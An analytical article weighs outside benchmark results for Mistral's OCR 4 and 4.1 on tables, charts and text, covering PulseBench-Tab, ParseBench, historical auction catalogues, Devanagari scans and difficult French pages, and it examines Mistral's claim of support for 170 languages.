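Two of Mistral's competitors have tested its newest models on the same 1,820 tables. In June 2026, Pulse scored OCR 4 at 86.2%, ahead of every system except Pulse's own. In October, LlamaIndex scored OCR 4.1 at 75% and ranked it eighth of nine models.

LlamaIndex also tested charts and text formatting, which olmOCR-bench and OmniDocBench don't cover. OCR 4.1 was level with the best models on plain text but well behind them on charts.

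### Pulse's test of OCR 4

Pulse's benchmark, PulseBench-Tab, consists of table images from 380 documents, such as financial filings and government reports, in nine languages. Annotators wrote out each table in HTML, and reviewers checked it cell by cell (Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues, *PulseBench-Tab*, 2026). The average table has 11 rows and five columns, and 48% of the tables have merged cells. Each image shows a single table, so a system doesn't have to find it on a page or separate it from the surrounding text.

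Pulse ran OCR 4 on the day Mistral released it, so its result is for version 4.0:

| System | Type | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse Ultra 2 | Document parser | 93.5 |
| **Mistral OCR 4.0** | **Document parser** | **86.2** |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | General-purpose model | 84.9 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose model | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | General-purpose model | 81.5 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | Document parser | 79.8 |
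| Reducto (Agentic) | Document parser | 79.5 |
| Reducto | Document parser | 71.8 |

OCR 4's lead over GPT-5.4 is small. If scores vary between tables with a standard deviation of about 25 points, the margin of error for each average is 1.96 × 25 ÷ √1,820, or 1.1 points. The true margin is probably larger, because the benchmark has about five tables per document. Pulse Ultra 2's lead of 7.3 points is too large to be due to chance.

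Pulse attributes its lead to how it handles merged cells, nested headers, footnoted figures and tables that continue across pages. Tables that continue across pages can't explain the lead, because every table in the benchmark fits on one page, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge. The other reasons are plausible, but Pulse published only an overall score for OCR 4, with no separate results for tables with merged cells.

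### How T-LAG scores a table

Pulse's metric is called T-LAG, short for Table Logical Adjacency Graph. It compares pairs of neighbouring cells, because a number is only useful if it is next to the right things. Take this small table, in which "Sales" is a single merged cell above both years:

| Sales | (same cell) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2025 |
| 410 | 455 |

Suppose a system reads every word and number correctly but puts "Sales" above 2024 only, with a blank cell above 2025. The original has six pairs of neighbours, and five of them survive:

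| Pair in the original | Also in the output? |
|---|---|
| Sales above 2024 | Yes |
| Sales above 2025 | No |
| 2024 above 410 | Yes |
| 2025 above 455 | Yes |
| 2024 left of 2025 | Yes |
| 410 left of 455 | Yes |

The output has seven pairs, because the blank cell creates two that aren't in the original: "Sales" to the left of the blank, and the blank above 2025. With S as the total credit for matched pairs, the score is

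T-LAG = 2 × S ÷ (pairs in the reference + pairs in the output)

which gives 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 7), or 0.77. In a table with ten rows of numbers instead of one, the same mistake would leave a score of 0.96.

A pair can also earn partial credit. For each cell, the scoring program calculates

similarity = (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text)⁷

and multiplies the results for the two cells in the pair. It then matches the pairs in the output to those in the reference so that the total credit is as high as possible.

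The seventh power makes the metric very strict. A cell with 90% of its characters right gets 0.48, and one with 80% right gets 0.21. If a system reproduces the small table's structure perfectly but reads 455 as 456, that cell's similarity drops to 0.06. This affects two pairs, so the table scores 0.69, which is lower than its score with the misplaced header.

Pandey and colleagues made the scoring this strict because a wrong number in a financial filing is unusable, however close it is. That makes sense for wrong numbers, but the formula penalizes harmless differences just as heavily. If the asterisks for bold text stay in the cell, "\*\*455\*\*" scores close to zero against "455".

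They also recalculated the scores with exponents of 8, 9 and 11, found the same order of systems each time, and concluded that the ranking doesn't depend on the exponent. But they tried only stricter settings. A lower exponent would have been a more useful check because it could help systems that get the structure right but make small spelling mistakes.

### Why LlamaIndex's score is 11 points lower

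Rangapur and colleagues tested OCR 4.1 on PulseBench-Tab for their report on OCRia-1, LlamaIndex's own model. OCR 4.1 averaged 0.75, with a median of 0.82, and reproduced 269 tables perfectly. OCRia-1 averaged 0.84 and reproduced 485 perfectly. Pulse measured 86.2% for OCR 4.0, which would have beaten OCRia-1, so LlamaIndex's claim to lead on tables depends partly on which of the two Mistral scores is right.

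LlamaIndex and Pulse used the same tables and metric. Both sell competing parsers, and each ranked its own product first. Only Mistral's system appears in both rankings, so there is no way to check whether LlamaIndex's set-up generally produces lower scores than Pulse's. Several differences could still explain the gap.

The available evidence suggests that OCR 4.1 is better at tables than 4.0. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral OCR 4.1 vs Cohere Parse* (2026), a review by a consultancy that sells neither product, lists corrected parsing of right-to-left tables among the fixes in 4.1. That should have helped with the benchmark's 146 Arabic tables.

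Missing tables probably don't explain why OCR 4.0 scored 86.2 and OCR 4.1 only 75. The benchmark leaves a table out of a system's average if the system returns nothing usable for it. OCR 4.1 returned a table for 97.7% of the images, and perfect scores on the other 2.3% would have raised its average only to 76. Pulse didn't publish this percentage for OCR 4.0. For missing tables to explain the gap, OCR 4.0 would have had to return nothing usable for at least 13% of the tables, all of them ones where OCR 4.1 scored zero. Some systems in Pulse's paper missed as many as 21%, but it's unlikely that OCR 4.0 missed 13% when 4.1 missed only 2.3%.

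This rule affects OCR 4.1's rank. Four of the models ahead of it returned usable tables for only 89% to 93% of the images. If missing tables counted as zero, OCR 4.1 would score about 0.73 and be roughly level with all four.

**Image size.** LlamaIndex limited the images to 2,560 pixels, about twice the size it used for whole pages on olmOCR-bench. Only 4% of the tables have more than 200 cells, so the limit probably made few of them hard to read.

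Mistral's default Markdown tables lose merged cells. LlamaIndex says it converted Markdown tables to HTML where the scoring program needed HTML, but this conversion doesn't restore merged cells. LlamaIndex doesn't say which table format it requested from Mistral.

Tables with merged cells have about four of them on average. In a table of 11 rows and five columns with four merged headers, replacing each header with one filled cell and one blank would lower the score from 1 to about 0.92. Only 48% of the tables have merged cells, so if that loss is typical, the score across the benchmark would fall by about 4 points. The format could therefore explain a good part of the 11-point gap, but probably not all of it. To explain the whole gap, it would have to lower the score by 23 points on every table with merged cells.

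LlamaIndex scored only the largest table in each answer. If OCR 4.1 split a table into two equal halves, LlamaIndex would ignore one half and the table would score about 0.67. Such splits could explain the whole gap only if they happened in about a third of the tables. Pandey and colleagues don't say how Pulse handles an answer with several tables.

Table format and split tables together seem the most likely explanation, but neither company has published enough detail to confirm it. An outsider could test how much the format matters by running all 1,820 images through OCR 4.1 once with Markdown and once with HTML. Each run would cost about $7 at Mistral's list price.

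### What ParseBench measures

LlamaIndex built ParseBench to test whether software can act on a parsed document without a person checking it. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 2,078 pages from insurance, finance, government and other documents. Unlike PulseBench-Tab, the benchmark uses whole pages, so a system also has to find the tables and charts. AI models drafted the reference answers and people corrected them.

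| Dimension | Pages | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text content | 507 | Return all the text in the right order, with nothing invented |
| Formatting | Same 507 | Keep formatting that carries meaning, such as crossed-out text |
| Tables | 503 | Keep each value with its headers |
| Charts | 568 | Write out the values as a table with the right labels |
| Visual grounding | 500 | Put each element's text in the right box, with the right type |

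Formatting matters when it changes what a document means. If a price list has $49.99 crossed out next to $39.99, plain text makes both prices look valid. The formatting score also covers headings, bold text, superscripts and formulas. For text styles, it penalizes adding formatting that isn't on the page more than missing formatting that is.

The table score is the average of two measures. One, called GriTS, compares the grids of cells. The other, TableRecordMatch, treats each row as a set of values labelled by their column headers. For a pair of matching rows, the score is

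cells with the same header and the same value ÷ all the different headers in either row

In the small sales table, the correct labels are "Sales 2024" and "Sales 2025". If "Sales" is missing above the second column and the program joins the two header rows, the output labels are "Sales 2024" and "2025". One value matches out of three different headers across the two versions, so the row scores 0.33. The same output scores 0.77 on T-LAG.

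T-LAG can also give the lower score. If a system swaps the two columns along with their headers, TableRecordMatch gives 1 because every value keeps its label, but T-LAG gives 0.67 because the neighbouring cells have changed. So a score of 0.74 on one benchmark and 0.75 on the other doesn't mean a system made the same mistakes on both.

### OCR 4.1 on ParseBench

Rangapur and colleagues compared OCR 4.1 with OCRia-1 and seven other models:

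| Dimension | OCR 4.1 | OCRia-1 | Best of the other seven | OCR 4.1's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text content | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Joint first |
| Formatting | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 3rd |
| Tables | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 8th |
| Charts | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 5th |
| **Mean** | **0.68** | **0.87** | **0.75** | **5th** |

OCR 4.1 can evidently read the words on these pages and loses points mainly on tables and charts. Without charts, its average would be 0.77, only 0.02 behind the best of the other seven but 0.12 behind OCRia-1.

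OCRia-1 leads partly because LlamaIndex trained it with rewards that included ParseBench's own table metric and a check based on ParseBench's chart test. OCR 4.1's gap to the other seven models is therefore better evidence of a weakness than its gap to OCRia-1, although some of those models' developers also used benchmark-style rewards in training.

The table format could have lowered OCR 4.1's score here too, perhaps by more than on PulseBench-Tab, because ParseBench penalizes lost headers heavily. LlamaIndex ran LightOnOCR-3 in a mode that scored 0.75 overall instead of one that scored 0.61, so it knew that a model's settings could matter a lot. But it doesn't say which options it chose for OCR 4.1.

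### Whether the chart score includes image annotation

Mistral's plain OCR normally outputs a chart only as a picture. Developers have to turn on Document AI's image annotation to get the chart's values.

The OCRia-1 report doesn't say whether annotation was on, but there are some clues. Liu (2026), LlamaIndex's chief executive, wrote a day after OCR 4's release that the model had no chart handling. By September, according to IntuitionLabs, the public ParseBench ranking listed "Mistral OCR 4" 49th of 96 and "Mistral OCR 4 (Annotation)" 28th. LlamaIndex's benchmark team had evidently tested the model with and without annotation, and annotation made a considerable difference.

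A chart score of 0.40 is also high for a system that leaves charts as pictures. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft's and Google's document services scored below 0.02 on charts, and Amazon's 0.06. LlamaIndex therefore probably tested OCR 4.1 with annotation on. Alternatively, OCR 4.1 without annotation may sometimes recognize a chart with printed values as a table.

If annotation was on, the 0.40 is a score for Document AI, and a customer who uses plain OCR should expect a much lower score. The result would also depend on the form LlamaIndex designed. If the form was set up to collect a short description of each picture, the output would score almost nothing on ParseBench, which checks for values in tables. Cropping could lower the score further, because a chart's title or legend may be outside the cropped region.

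A score of 0.40 can include many values that were only slightly wrong. ParseBench checks up to ten values per chart, and if the values aren't printed on the chart, an answer normally has to be within 1% of the reference. In one example from the OCRia-1 report, the model read two bars as 58 and 98 when the expected values were 60 and 100. ParseBench counted both as misses, along with four of the other eight values it checked, though each was off by only one or two units. Those readings are accurate enough for spotting a trend, but not for copying exact figures into an account.

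The chart result is hard to reconcile with Rogo's statement, in Mistral's release post, that OCR 4 matched leading agentic parsers on documents full of charts. On ParseBench, LlamaIndex's agentic parser scored 0.78 for charts, almost twice OCR 4.1's score. But Rogo measured answers to financial questions, and reports often repeat a chart's important numbers in the text or a table. Rogo may also have used annotation. Its result could be accurate for its own work but of little use to someone who needs the data from every chart.

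### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Cohere

Many companies would compare OCR 4 with a document service from their cloud provider. The AI company Cohere also sells a parser, Cohere Parse, and published a comparison with "Mistral OCR 4" when it launched the product in August. The table gives ParseBench scores as percentages:

| System | Tester | Tables | Charts | Text content | Formatting | Visual grounding |
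|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | Rangapur and colleagues | 74 | 40 | 90 | 66 | – |
| Mistral OCR 4 | Cohere (2026) | 73.9 | – | 89.5 | 60.1 | – |
| Cohere Parse | Cohere | 87.0 | – | 86.6 | 64.0 | – |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Zhang and colleagues | 86.0 | 1.6 | 84.9 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| AWS Textract | Zhang and colleagues | 84.6 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 3.7 | 70.4 |
| Google Cloud Document AI | Zhang and colleagues | 55.1 | 1.4 | 83.7 | 50.5 | 61.3 |

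OCR 4.1 scored higher than all three cloud services on text, formatting and charts, but on tables it scored 12 points lower than Microsoft's service and 11 lower than Amazon's. The results for the cloud services date from April, and those companies may have improved their products since then.

The systems rank differently on PulseBench-Tab. Pandey and colleagues scored Azure at 76.1% and Textract at 60.3%, both well below Pulse's 86.2% for OCR 4.0. LlamaIndex's 75% for OCR 4.1 is close to that Azure score and well above Textract's. Differences between languages explain much of Textract's low average. It scored 72.4% on English tables, close to Azure's 74.6%, but only 32.4% on Chinese tables. Over half of ParseBench's table pages come from US insurance filings, so its results are more relevant to a company with English insurance documents.

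Cohere Parse's overall lead over OCR 4 comes from tables. It averages 79.2 across the three dimensions, compared with 74.5 for OCR 4, but OCR 4 is 2.9 points ahead on text content. Cohere left out charts and visual grounding because it considers them outside the product's scope. That is reasonable for describing its own product, but it means the comparison doesn't test bounding boxes, one of OCR 4's main selling points.

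Cohere's table score for OCR 4 is almost the same as LlamaIndex's for OCR 4.1. This could be independent confirmation, but only if Cohere ran Mistral's model itself rather than taking the result from LlamaIndex's public ranking. Cohere's "Mistral OCR 4" may also have been version 4.1, since that name had pointed to 4.1 in Mistral's API since July.

IntuitionLabs found no entry for Cohere Parse on three public rankings in early September, so those rankings couldn't confirm Cohere's lead. The review says the makers of all three benchmarks have no stake in the results, but ParseBench comes from LlamaIndex, which sells a parser that competes with Cohere's and Mistral's.

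Evidence on OCR 4's bounding boxes is limited. Liu called them competitive but gave no score in the post, and LlamaIndex left visual grounding out of the October comparison because OCRia-1 doesn't produce boxes. ParseBench's location test is also fairly lenient. A box must cover at least half of the right region, and at least a fifth of the box must lie inside that region. A box five times as large as the region could therefore pass if it also had the right label and text. According to IntuitionLabs, OCR 4.1 fixed a problem with boxes drifting away from the content they marked, so results for 4.0 may understate how well the current version does.

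Price could matter more than a few points of accuracy. IntuitionLabs lists these standard prices per 1,000 pages:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Cohere Parse | $1.50 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | $4, or $5 with annotation |
| Azure, ready-made models | $10 |
| Google, layout parser | $10 |
| Amazon, tables | $15 |

General-purpose models cost more than OCR 4. In ParseBench's April tests, GPT-5.4 cost about $29 per 1,000 pages and Claude Opus 4.6 about $58. If their prices were similar in Pulse's test, OCR 4 matched their table scores there for roughly a seventh of GPT-5.4's cost and a fourteenth of Claude Opus 4.6's.

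### A test on historical auction catalogues

The most favourable outside result comes from researchers who don't sell OCR software. In *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026) at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg wanted to turn old German sales catalogues into a database. Historians use such catalogues to trace who owned an artwork, including works the Nazis looted. The researchers tested six systems on 152 pages, containing 1,378 lots, from five catalogues printed between 1908 and 1935.

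For each lot, a system had to copy the description and fill in fields such as artist, title, date and size. The researchers scored the fields from 0 to 1 with ANLS\*, which compares the text in each field and penalizes missing or invented fields. They also calculated a character error rate for the copied description.

| System | Field score | Field score with unmatched lots | Character error rate | Seconds per page |
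|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-OCR | 0.87 | 0.69 | 3% | 30 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 13% | 159 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10% | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 16% | 79 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 21% | 17 |
| InternVL3 (8-bit) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 24% | 68 |

The researchers recommend Mistral-OCR to institutions that can pay for an API and whose data isn't sensitive. They don't say which version they tested, so the result may be for OCR 3, 4 or 4.1. The Gemini model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. The researchers left out the most advanced general-purpose models because of cost and repeated timeouts, so the test doesn't show whether Mistral would have beaten them.

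Mistral-OCR also had an advantage because the researchers used its output as the first draft of the reference answers. One annotator then reviewed and corrected every lot, but if the annotator missed a small spelling mistake, Mistral-OCR could make the same mistake again and get full credit. Zinnen and colleagues therefore call its field score an optimistic upper bound. They say the other systems' scores are unaffected, but a system that read a word correctly would lose credit if the reference still misspelled it.

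Mistral-OCR's lead in field scores also depends on which lots are counted. The main score includes only lots whose number matches one in the reference, because software can easily filter out entries without a lot number. When the researchers also counted unmatched lots, Mistral-OCR fell to 0.69, the same as Gemma4-31B, a model they ran through a publicly funded academic service. Mistral-OCR's character error rate stayed at 3% while Gemma's rose to 21%, so its advantage in copying text was more robust than its advantage in dividing a page into lots.

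Some of the remaining errors had little to do with reading characters. In one case, Mistral-OCR copied an artist's name from the heading above a lot into the lot's description. It also often added "cm" to heights and widths, which lowered the scores for those fields to 0.75 even when the numbers were right. These mistakes may come from the second model, which fills in the form, rather than from the OCR model.

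An error rate of 3% means about four wrong characters in a typical 135-character description. That is good enough for searching a catalogue, but a wrong digit in a date or a misspelt name could lead a historian to the wrong painting. The researchers strongly recommend checking the results by hand, whichever system an institution uses.

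## What the claim of 170 languages covers and what has been tested

Mistral says OCR 4 supports 170 languages in 10 groups, but it gives only one average score, .98, for its private multilingual test and no scores for individual languages. The outside tests that identify the version as OCR 4 give separate scores only for English and French. OCR 4 may well read dozens of other languages accurately, but these results don't show which ones.

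### What it takes to support a language

A developer who says a product supports a language may mean that it accepts pages in that language, recognizes the script, or reads the text accurately.

An OCR system may accept a page in a language it can't read. The examples in Mistral's guide have no language setting, so a developer can send a page in any language and will probably get some text back. Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, tried LlamaIndex's parser, LlamaParse, on images in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. LlamaParse accepted the images but returned Latin letters for every one, possibly because of a wrong setting, and Singh left it out of the results.

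A system can also mistake one script for another. On the day of OCR 4's release, a user on Hacker News (2026) tried it on handwriting in Malayalam, a language of southern India. It read ordinary handwriting accurately but mistook a slightly different style for Kannada, a neighbouring language with its own script. The user said a model from the Indian company Sarvam read the sample with one error. One user's few samples can't show how often the mistake happens, but Mistral names both languages in its own multilingual test.

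Accurate reading is harder again, because a system can return the right alphabet and still get many of the words wrong.

### Why there are more languages than scripts

Many languages share a script, so a developer can add dozens of languages to a list without the model having to learn a new alphabet. Datalab (2026) publishes separate scores for its model Chandra 2 in 42 languages. These use only 16 writing systems, and half of the languages use the Latin alphabet.

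Developers also count languages differently. IRIS's *Supported languages*, which covers another company's OCR software, lists American and British English separately. It lists Norwegian three times, once under its general name and once for each of its two written standards. It also includes "Numeric", "Banking fonts" and "No language, Latin alphabet". A count of 170 could include entries like these, or only clearly distinct languages.

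A system that reads a script well in one language may do much worse in another. Chandra 2's scores vary widely within some scripts:

| Script | Chandra 2's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Latin | Portuguese 95.2, Polish 91.5, Turkish 84.1, Vietnamese 80.4, Javanese 73.2 |
| Cyrillic | Ukrainian 91.0, Serbian 90.3, Russian 85.5 |
| Devanagari | Hindi 78.4, Marathi 75.0, Sanskrit 51.1 |
| Arabic | Persian 75.1, Arabic 68.4, Urdu 43.2 |

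Datalab's test also covers tables, mathematics, reading order and layout, so the choice of pages may explain some of the differences, but probably not all of the 27-point gap between Hindi and Sanskrit or the 32-point gap between Persian and Urdu.

Accents and dots are one reason for such gaps. In Turkish, "kır" means countryside and "kir" means dirt, and only the dot distinguishes them. Vietnamese often puts two marks on one vowel, which are easy to misread on a faint scan. Accents can also cause scoring errors. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so a scoring program may count a correct reading as wrong unless the tester first converts all text to the same form, as Singh did.

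Arabic script is hard for OCR because most letters connect to their neighbours and change shape with their position in a word, and several differ only in the number or position of their dots. Urdu publishers also tend to use Nastaliq, a style in which the letters of a word descend diagonally and overlap. This may partly explain Chandra 2's low Urdu score.

OCR systems can put right-to-left text in the wrong order. Arabic runs from right to left, but the numbers within it run from left to right, and the first column of an Arabic table is usually on the right. A system can read every cell correctly and still return the columns in reverse order. OCR 4.0 apparently had some trouble of this kind, since IntuitionLabs lists right-to-left tables among the fixes in 4.1.

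Accuracy also depends on how much text in a language the model was trained on. A vision-language model identifies unclear letters partly from patterns it learned in that text, much as a person uses context to read bad handwriting. There is far more Hindi than Sanskrit online, so a model that recognizes every clearly printed Devanagari letter can still misread unclear ones in Sanskrit.

### What Mistral has published

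In March 2025, Mistral said its first OCR model could read "thousands of scripts, fonts, and languages across all continents", according to Campus Technology's *Mistral AI Introduces AI-Powered OCR* (2025). Most of those thousands must have been fonts and languages, because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, covers fewer than 200 scripts. Mistral gave accuracy figures for 11 languages at the time.

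When Mistral introduced Document AI, The Decoder's *Mistral's Document AI extracts text from documents and notes with high accuracy* reported support for more than 40 languages. The figure of 170 came with OCR 4 in June 2026.

Mistral's developer guide still says the service "performs strongly across more than 40 languages" and links to what it calls the full list. The guide includes features that arrived with OCR 4.1, so Mistral edited it after the release post claimed 170 languages. Perhaps nobody updated that line, or both numbers may be right if OCR 4 reads about 40 languages well and the other 130 with less certain results.

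The release post doesn't list the 170 languages, and neither does Mistral's model card for OCR 4.0. The Microsoft Azure catalogue entry repeats the claim of 170 languages in 10 groups and advertises high-quality output, but it doesn't list the languages either. On release day, a Hacker News user asked for the full list and results by language.

Mistral's main evidence is Crawl Multilingual, which has these eight groups:

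| Group in Crawl Multilingual | Languages Mistral names |
|---|---|
| English | English |
| Chinese | Chinese |
| Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian | None |
| Specialized | Hindi, Japanese, Georgian, Bengali, Armenian, Hebrew, Greek, Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada, Telugu |

Mistral names 14 languages, or 8% of the 170. The five regional groups must contain others, but the post doesn't give the number or the reason why the claim has 10 groups and the test has 8. Mistral may have merged some groups for the test or left two out.

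Users noted that Mistral's chart labels the specialized group "Rare Languages", although Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Japanese more than 100 million. One user took "rare" to mean under-represented in the training data. Script may explain the grouping better, since each of its twelve languages has a writing system that none of the others uses. That would also explain why Hebrew isn't in the Middle Eastern group and Japanese isn't in the East Asian one.

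If so, the group is a good test of unusual scripts but a poor test of smaller languages in common scripts. Yoruba and Hausa, for example, are major Nigerian languages that use the Latin alphabet with a few extra letters or marks. Mistral doesn't name an African language in any of the eight groups, though a list of 170 languages would probably include several.

The human comparison adds little, since Mistral published no results by language and the sample for each language was probably small.

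### How an average of .98 can hide a weak language

Suppose that Crawl Multilingual's overall score is the plain average of its eight groups, and that seven of them score .99. The specialized group would then need only .91 for an overall score of .98:

(7 × .99 + .91) ÷ 8 = .98

Now suppose that the .91 is the average of the group's twelve languages, and that eleven of them score .98. The twelfth could score as low as .14:

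(11 × .98 + .14) ÷ 12 = .91

The output for a page in that language would be useless, but the overall score would still be .98. OCR 4 could also still lead the specialized group, because its average of .91 on the twelve languages would be 31 points above a rival's average of .60.

An average over pages could also hide a failure in one language. If only ten of 1,000 test pages were in Kannada, OCR 4 could score zero on all ten and still reach .98 overall by averaging .99 on the rest. Mistral doesn't say whether it averaged over groups, languages or pages.

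There is no sign that OCR 4 fails this badly in any of the twelve languages, and Mistral says it maintains high accuracy across the group.

It is also unclear what a score of .98 measures. If it is the share of characters that OCR 4 reads correctly, a page of 2,000 characters would have about 40 errors. If it is a pass rate or a similarity score, the number of errors could be quite different.

### Mistral's lead on low-resource languages

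Mistral says OCR 4's lead is widest on specialized languages and on low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training. It says many competing systems become much less accurate on these languages.

Datalab's results support the part about competitors. Its table includes ten of the twelve languages in Mistral's specialized group, all except Georgian and Armenian. These are the average scores for those ten and for the other 32:

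| System | Ten specialized languages (%) | Other 32 languages (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra 2 | 73 | 83 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 81 | −27 |
| Chandra 1 | 48 | 76 | −28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 74 | −44 |

GPT-5 mini scored 82.4% in Greek and 76.1% in Japanese, but only 8.1% in Tamil and 9.9% in Telugu. A model that reads Tamil and Telugu competently could easily score 50 points higher in those languages, so Mistral's claim of an unusually wide lead is believable, at least against some general-purpose models.

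But Datalab didn't test OCR 4, so its table doesn't measure OCR 4's accuracy in these languages. Chandra 2 lost only 10 points in that table, so not every rival degrades sharply. A comparison of OCR 4 with Chandra 2 in each of the twelve languages would matter most to a buyer, but Mistral hasn't published one in the text of its post.

Average scores tend to fall further as more languages are tested. Datalab also compared Chandra 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 languages, and Chandra 2 averaged 72.7% while Gemini averaged 60.8%. If those 90 include the 42 languages above, with the same scores, Chandra 2 averages about 66% in the other 48. Mistral claims to support 80 more languages than Datalab tested, and most of the extra ones probably have even less training text.

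### Hindi sentences and Sanskrit scans

Singh's study is the most detailed outside test of a Mistral model on an Indian script. Singh calls the system "Mistral OCR" and gives no version. The study dates from June 2026, and Mistral switched the name "mistral-ocr-latest" from OCR 3 to OCR 4 on 23 June, so Singh could have tested either version.

Devanagari is harder for a computer to segment than the Latin alphabet. A horizontal line connects the letters of a word, vowel signs can stand above, below or beside a consonant, and consonants merge into combined shapes called conjuncts. The syllable "kṣi" (क्षि) looks like one unit but is stored as four characters. If a system drops the vowel sign, a reader sees the wrong syllable, but the character error rate is based on one error in four characters. Singh acknowledges that this metric understates structural mistakes.

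For the first part of the test, Singh displayed 100 Hindi sentences in five fonts on a white background and ran ten systems on the images. Mistral OCR had a character error rate of 1.87%, the fifth lowest. It came second on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short sequences of characters and words the output shares with the reference, with a score of 97.6. All ten systems scored between 91 and 98, so they differed little on clean Hindi text.

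Singh then made blurred, noisy and low-resolution copies of the images. Mistral OCR has no results on these because, to limit costs, Singh tested the paid services only on the clean images and on real scans. Singh ran the damaged copies through six systems on a local machine, and five of them performed fairly well. The sixth, a specialized OCR model called DeepSeek-OCR, had an average error rate that rose from 3.6% to 111.8% on blurred images. Its median error rate was still only 1.5%, but on 2% of the images it produced far too much text, up to 71.6 times the correct length.

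The real scans separated the systems much more clearly. Singh used 300 images of words and short phrases from old printed Sanskrit texts:

| System | chrF++ | Median error rate | Mean error rate | Images with an error rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.3 | 0% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2 | 0% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral OCR | 77.6 | 0% | 90.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.2 | 0% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
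| GPT-5.5 | 58.5 | 12.5% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EasyOCR | 58.3 | 16.7% | 34.3% | 26.3% |

Mistral OCR read at least half of the images perfectly, so its median error rate is zero. But it failed badly on 24 of the 300, compared with two each for Gemini and Claude. If those 24 images account for nearly all of its errors, their average error rate is about 1,100%, or eleven wrong characters for every character in the reference text. Its output was also 1.8 times as long as the reference text on average. Both figures suggest that it repeated or invented text on some images.

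Singh says that Mistral, Gemini and Claude mostly held up on the real scans. That is fair for a typical image, but the failures would matter more to someone digitizing a whole archive. Mistral OCR did about as badly on failures as GPT-5.5 and worse than Qwen3-VL-8B, which anyone can run on a single graphics card. Output that is many times too long is at least easy to detect automatically.

The test may also understate the accuracy of Mistral OCR, which Mistral designed for whole pages. A cropped image of a single word provides no layout and very little context. In a five-character word, three mistakes put the error rate above 50%. Results might be better on a full page of Sanskrit.

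The drop from 97.6 to 77.6 on chrF++ reflects differences in language, quality and length between the clean images and the real ones. Datalab's scores for Chandra 2 suggest that Sanskrit alone could account for much of the drop.

The study shows that a high rank in English is a poor predictor of performance on Devanagari. Ai2's olmOCR-7B scored only 40.5 on the real scans. OCR 4's result on olmOCR-bench, Ai2's English benchmark, is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles Hindi.

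### Difficult French pages

OCR 4.1 did poorly on fr-bench-pdf2md, a public benchmark of 721 French pages that its creators selected for difficulty, even though French should be one of OCR 4's easier languages. French uses the Latin alphabet, there is plenty of French text to train on, and Mistral is a French company. Rangapur and colleagues tested nine systems on the benchmark, including LlamaIndex's own OCRia-1. It has 2,318 pass-or-fail tests in the style of olmOCR-bench, and the overall score is the share of tests that a system passes.

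| Category | OCR 4.1 | Best score | OCR 4.1's rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 55.8 | 78.5 | 4th |
| Forms | 39.4 | 49.6 | 5th |
| Long tables, first set | 69.4 | 83.2 | 6th |
| Long tables, second set | 59.8 | 81.9 | Joint 7th |
| Multi-column pages | 73.3 | 84.8 | Joint 7th |
| Handwriting | 11.5 | 41.2 | 8th |
| Tiny text | 57.4 | 83.2 | 9th |
| **Overall** | **54.1** | **72.1** | **7th** |

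The margin of error for OCR 4.1's overall score is about 2 points, or somewhat more because each page has about three tests. This makes its rank uncertain, because the systems in fourth to eighth place are within 3.4 points of each other. OCRia-1's 18-point lead over OCR 4.1 is far too large to be due to chance. LlamaIndex, which ran the test, sells a competing parser, but LightOn's latest model scored 71.4 and was almost as far ahead of OCR 4.1.

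These scores reflect the difficulty of the pages as well as the language. No system passed even half of the tests on forms or handwriting. The handwriting result is the most worrying for Mistral, which advertises handwriting as a strength on Microsoft's catalogue page. However, Surya OCR 2 scored lower on handwriting, at 1.8.

Two categories have close equivalents in olmOCR-bench, whose pages are in English. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each system lost on the French pages:

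| Category | OCR 4.1, English | OCR 4.1, French | Average of the other eight, English | Average of the other eight, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-column pages | 84.5 | 73.3 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Tiny text | 91.2 | 57.4 | 90.2 | 73.2 |

As a group, the systems scored lower on the French pages, so those pages are probably harder. But OCR 4.1 lost about twice as many points as the others on average. French itself may be part of the reason, because accents on tiny letters are easy to miss and an exact test fails a phrase with one accent missing. LlamaIndex's set-up may be another. LightOn produced OCR 4.1's English scores, while LlamaIndex ran the French test with images of 2,048 pixels on the longer side and may have chosen options that didn't suit Mistral's model.

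Judging by the graphics scores, LlamaIndex probably had one of those options, Document AI's image annotation, turned on here too. OCR 4.1 got 55.8 on French graphics, while dots.mocr and Surya OCR 2, which scored almost nothing on charts in ParseBench, got about 26.

### Arabic and the other gaps

Arabic is a major test of any claim to wide language coverage. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on 315 pages, 174 of them Arabic, but did not include Mistral. Datalab's, Microsoft's and Google's services had the lowest average character error rates, between 14.5% and 15.2%, and the researchers detected no difference between the three.

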